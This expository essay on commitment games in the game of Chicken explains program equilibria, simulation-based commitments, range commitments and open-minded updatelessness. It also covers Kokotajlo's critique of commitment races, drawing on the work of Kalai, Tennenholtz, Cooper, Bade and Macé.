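Each rule in the last row is a complete policy and works against a driver whose act is fixed. The two rules contradict each other only when paired. A parliament that declares two conflicting laws unrepealable can find the conflict by reading its own statutes, but Alice can't find hers by studying her rule alone. The rules in the middle rows fail less severely, because they allow two outcomes but don't select one. If each driver promises to do the same as the other, both the best joint result and the crash remain possible.

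### Limiting what a commitment may respond to

Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by restricting the conditions that a commitment can contain. In their model, each player hands the decision to a device, such as a lawyer, an advertisement or a program. A device can respond to the other player's device, but not to the act that device chooses. Whoever sets up the system lists the permitted devices and specifies what each will do in every possible pairing. The list can include devices called "same" and "opposite", but that person must still specify an act for each when the two are paired, so one of the names will be inaccurate.

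For the shops, an advertisement becomes a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper or a legal authority check that every permitted advertisement yields a definite price against every other, and reject vague ones.

Even with these restrictions, Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game has a set of devices that can support every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. In Chicken that minimum is −1, because a driver can always swerve. The drivers could therefore commit to both swerving, or to tossing a coin to decide who swerves. They don't need a trusted person to toss it. Each device secretly picks heads or tails, and Alice goes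 straight if the picks match, while Bob goes straight if they differ. As long as one device picks at random, the other can't shift the odds.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, reached a similar result with computer programs. The players submit programs that can read each other's text before they act. In Chicken, both drivers could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, swerve. Otherwise, go straight.*

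Two copies of this program both swerve, so each driver gets −0.5. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who goes straight, and gets −1 at best. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's programs can compare texts but contain no loops, so every program stops and produces an answer. Alice can't submit "do whatever Bob does" and has to rewrite it as a rule about the text of Bob's program.

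This restriction makes the programs brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of such a program, the two versions will treat each other as enemies. In Chicken, a stray comma in Bob's copy would be enough to cause a crash, even though both drivers meant to swerve. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* raises the same problem for devices in general. If they respond to each other's identity, they can't cooperate reliably with a different device that would have made the same decisions.

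A program could instead run the other program. If both programs do this, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on forever. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs fail to stop. Oesterheld's earlier design for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, prevents this regress with a little randomness. Adapted to Chicken, the program swerves immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two copies of this program play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that swerves immediately, and every program above it copies that, so both drivers swerve. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations.

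The same trick gives the contradictory pair an outcome. Let Alice's program be the one just described, with ε = 0.1, and let Bob's run Alice's and do the opposite. If Alice's program goes straight with probability a, Bob's goes straight with probability 1 − a, so

a = 0.9 × (1 − a), which gives a = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47.

Alice goes straight 47 percent of the time and Bob 53 percent. Their simulations are independent, so they crash in about 25 percent of games. There is no longer a contradiction, because each program responds to a separate trial run of the other rather than to what the other does on the road.

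With three players, the original design may never stop running, because each simulation starts nearly two new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw a random number of steps, then run the others as though they were at earlier steps. If the programs share a source of randomness, they can reach almost every result that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based method can do this without shared randomness.

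All these schemes guarantee that commitments have an outcome, but not a good one. Each still lets both drivers submit "go straight, whatever the other program is". They also support unequal results, such as 0 for Alice and −1 for Bob, as easily as equal ones, so Alice still has a reason to publish her program first.

### Ruling acts out instead of fixing one

In *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), players can commit without settling on a single act. Two players first each choose a range of acts to keep, without seeing the other's choice. They then see both ranges, and each picks an act from their own. The model needs acts that lie on a continuous scale, such as tax rates, so it doesn't apply directly to Chicken, where a driver can only keep both acts or give one up.

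The players would gain little from the first stage if they had to either fix one act or keep them all. Keeping a range of acts lets them reach many more results. In one example, the first player picks a number y₁ and the second picks a number y₂, each from 0 to 2. The first player gets y₁ / (y₁/4 + y₂) − y₁, and the second loses 20 for every unit of y₁. The third row below is an added comparison.

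| Commitment | His number | Her number | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1.33 | −19.52 |
| He rules out everything below 0.89; she fixes 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.78 | −17.79 |
| He fixes 0.89; she stays free | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 | −17.78 |
| She fixes 1; he stays free | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.11 |

Both players do better in the second row than with no commitment. By ruling out low numbers, he prevents her from driving him down to 0, as she does in the last row. He also benefits from keeping the higher numbers available. She would slightly prefer 0.22 to 0.11, but if she chose it, he would raise his number to about 1 and she would lose far more than she gained. If he fixed 0.89, he could no longer respond, and he would end up worse off than if he had never committed. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) explains more generally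 that players in such models prefer sets to single acts because the acts they keep let them make credible threats.

Bade and colleagues also prove that the players can reach any result available to them by having one player fix a single act and the other cut off one end of the scale at the best reply to that act. The second row of the table has this form. Letting the players tighten their ranges gradually over many rounds makes no difference. They usually can't reach an efficient result, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Bade and colleagues apply this to two countries that keep taxes on capital too low because each fears losing investment to the other. A treaty that commits each country to a range of rates can make both better off without anyone to enforce it, but it can't raise taxes to the level that would be best for both.

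These players can choose any range. Bizzotto and colleagues show that a player with a poor selection of possible commitments can do worse than a player who cannot commit at all. In their example, a leading firm has to commit either to an output between 1/8 and 1/3 or to an output outside that range. If it chooses the second set, its rival may expect it to produce 1/8 and therefore produce a lot. The leader's best reply would be about 0.23, but its commitment rules that out. It produces 1/8, the nearest output still allowed, as the rival expected. To avoid this outcome, the leader may choose the first set and produce 1/3. Its profit is then about 0.081, compared with 0.124 if neither firm could commit. This result depends on the gap in the middle of the second set. If the available sets divide the scale into unbroken ranges, the leader never gets less than its lowest equilibrium profit without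 commitment.

### A driver Alice has not thought of

In all these models, the players know what kinds of opponent they might meet. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do without knowing this. In their version of Chicken, Bob moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. But Bob predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best reply to it. He swerves if she would go straight whatever he did, which gives her 0, but goes straight if she would swerve in response, which gives her −1. An updateless Alice therefore adopts the policy of always going straight.

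Suppose some drivers never swerve, whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", although the category includes drivers who have unusual preferences or who predicted wrongly. Let p be the prior probability that Alice's opponent is one of them.

| Alice's policy | Opponent who predicts and adapts | Opponent who never swerves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | −10p |
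| Swerve if the opponent goes straight | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should adopt the second policy if −1 is greater than −10p, which means if p is above 1/10.

Alice can't do this calculation if it hasn't occurred to her that a driver might never swerve. The usual rules for revising probabilities don't help, because they only move probability among possibilities she has already thought of. She sets off with the policy of always going straight, sure that her opponent will swerve. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might never swerve.

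A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and keeps going. She is dynamically consistent, and she will crash into anyone who never swerves. Her policy may also give her no usable action, as it would if she discovered that her car can't go straight on this road.

An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to such drivers at the outset if she had thought of them. She then considers the policies consistent with what she has done so far and follows the one that would have been best given that probability. Macé and colleagues call this version ex-ante optimal ("ex ante" means "before the event"). If she decides the probability should have been 0.5, she swerves.

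If she decides that p should have been 0.05, always going straight is worth −0.5 on average and swerving is worth −1, so she keeps going. An opponent who had predicted this would have swerved, so the man coming towards her must be one who never swerves, and she knowingly drives into him. She has revised her starting beliefs to include such a driver, but she hasn't used the evidence that she is facing one. Like the man who reaches for the box with the bomb, she is following a policy that was good on average even in the one case where it is terrible.

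### Why she can't always have both

An ordinary Bob can take advantage of the open-minded Alice who would swerve. He predicts that she will swerve as soon as she thinks of drivers who never do, so he drives straight to make her think of them, and she swerves. Against the closed-minded Alice, he would have swerved himself. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and if the agent's best policies after that discovery do worse against this adversary than its earlier best policies would have done.

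Their third version is meant to prevent this. An unexploitable Alice is open-minded unless changing her policy would make her exploitable, in which case she does what she would have done before. She can still respond to a new idea that no opponent could use to his advantage, but in this game she has to go straight.

| Version of Alice | Against Bob | Against a driver who never swerves | Average if p = 0.05 | Average if p = 0.5 |
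|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Ex-ante optimal, if p = 0.05 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | |
| Ex-ante optimal, if p = 0.5 | −1 | −1 | | −1 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |

The two goals conflict when p is above 1/10, because Alice can't tell whether a driver coming straight at her is bluffing and so must respond the same way to bluffers and non-bluffers. She must go straight to give Bob no reason to bluff, but she must swerve to do best on average. If she could tell which drivers were bluffing, she could go straight at them and swerve for the others. When p is below 1/10, going straight achieves both goals. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable one gives up too much to avoid exploitation.

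The answer then depends on p, and their theory includes no method for setting it. If Alice gives equal probability to each kind of opponent she can think of, p is 1/2 as soon as she thinks of a second kind. She might do better to consider what makes drivers the way they are, and how often that would produce one who never swerves. Some philosophers and economists hold that a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Others dispute that rule, and it doesn't directly limit how much probability the new possibility gets. Alice could also have reserved some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". This might have made her more cautious about committing, but it wouldn't settle what she should do once she had thought of it.

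### What a rival can make her think of

Kokotajlo doubts that open-mindedness solves the problem of commitment races. If agents revise their starting beliefs whenever somebody surprises them, they have a reason to race to surprise each other with new ideas. A rival can commit to some outlandish threat that Alice has never considered. When she finds out, she will work out what she should have planned for such people, and she may give in.

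Defenders of the proposal reply that Alice loses nothing she was entitled to keep. If she had known from the beginning about drivers who never swerve, she would have chosen to swerve, and Bob would have taken advantage of that too. Rivals can only make her aware of things she would have wanted to take into account anyway. On this view, the policy that is best on average leaves her open to exploitation, and she has to accept this if she accepts her new probabilities. Kokotajlo answers that this is no more comforting than ordinary exploitation. People who give in to threats also do what is best for them once threatened, and they still wish they weren't the sort of people others threaten.

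Much of this disagreement depends on who counts towards p. Alice should count only drivers who would go straight whatever her policy was. A man who throws out his steering wheel because he correctly foresees that she will give way doesn't count, however crazy he looks, since he would have kept it if he had foreseen that she would go straight. A man who wrongly expects her to give way does count, because he goes straight even when her policy is to do the same. If she estimates p well, the defenders' reply succeeds, because by swerving she gives up 1 against bluffers to save 9 against people whom no policy of hers could have changed. If she gives every newly imagined reckless driver a probability of 1/2, Kokotajlo's worry is justified, and anyone with a new threat can make her swerve.

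Kokotajlo grants that open-mindedness may reduce the problem. A rival who does something Alice has already considered doesn't change her starting beliefs, so he has to do something she hasn't thought of. Under open-minded updatelessness, Alice keeps her commitment when she gets new evidence about possibilities she already knew of, but can revise it when she discovers a new possibility. Hammond's agent also revises its decision tree when new branches appear, but it then chooses afresh, whereas Alice asks what she should have chosen at the start.

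In practice, a single event can fall on both sides of the boundary between ideas and evidence. Seeing a car come straight at her gives Alice the idea of a driver who never swerves, and it is also evidence that she has met one. She has to accept the idea and ignore the evidence. Separating the two is even harder if she thinks of a mathematical claim and sees its proof at the same moment, because nobody has a settled account of how likely she should have found the claim before seeing the proof.

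An open-minded agent may not stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to close its mind only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it feared coming to hold beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. For example, rivals may find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective. That advantage could be decisive in a commitment race, so an agent that expects one has a reason to close its mind before it has thought of everything that matters.
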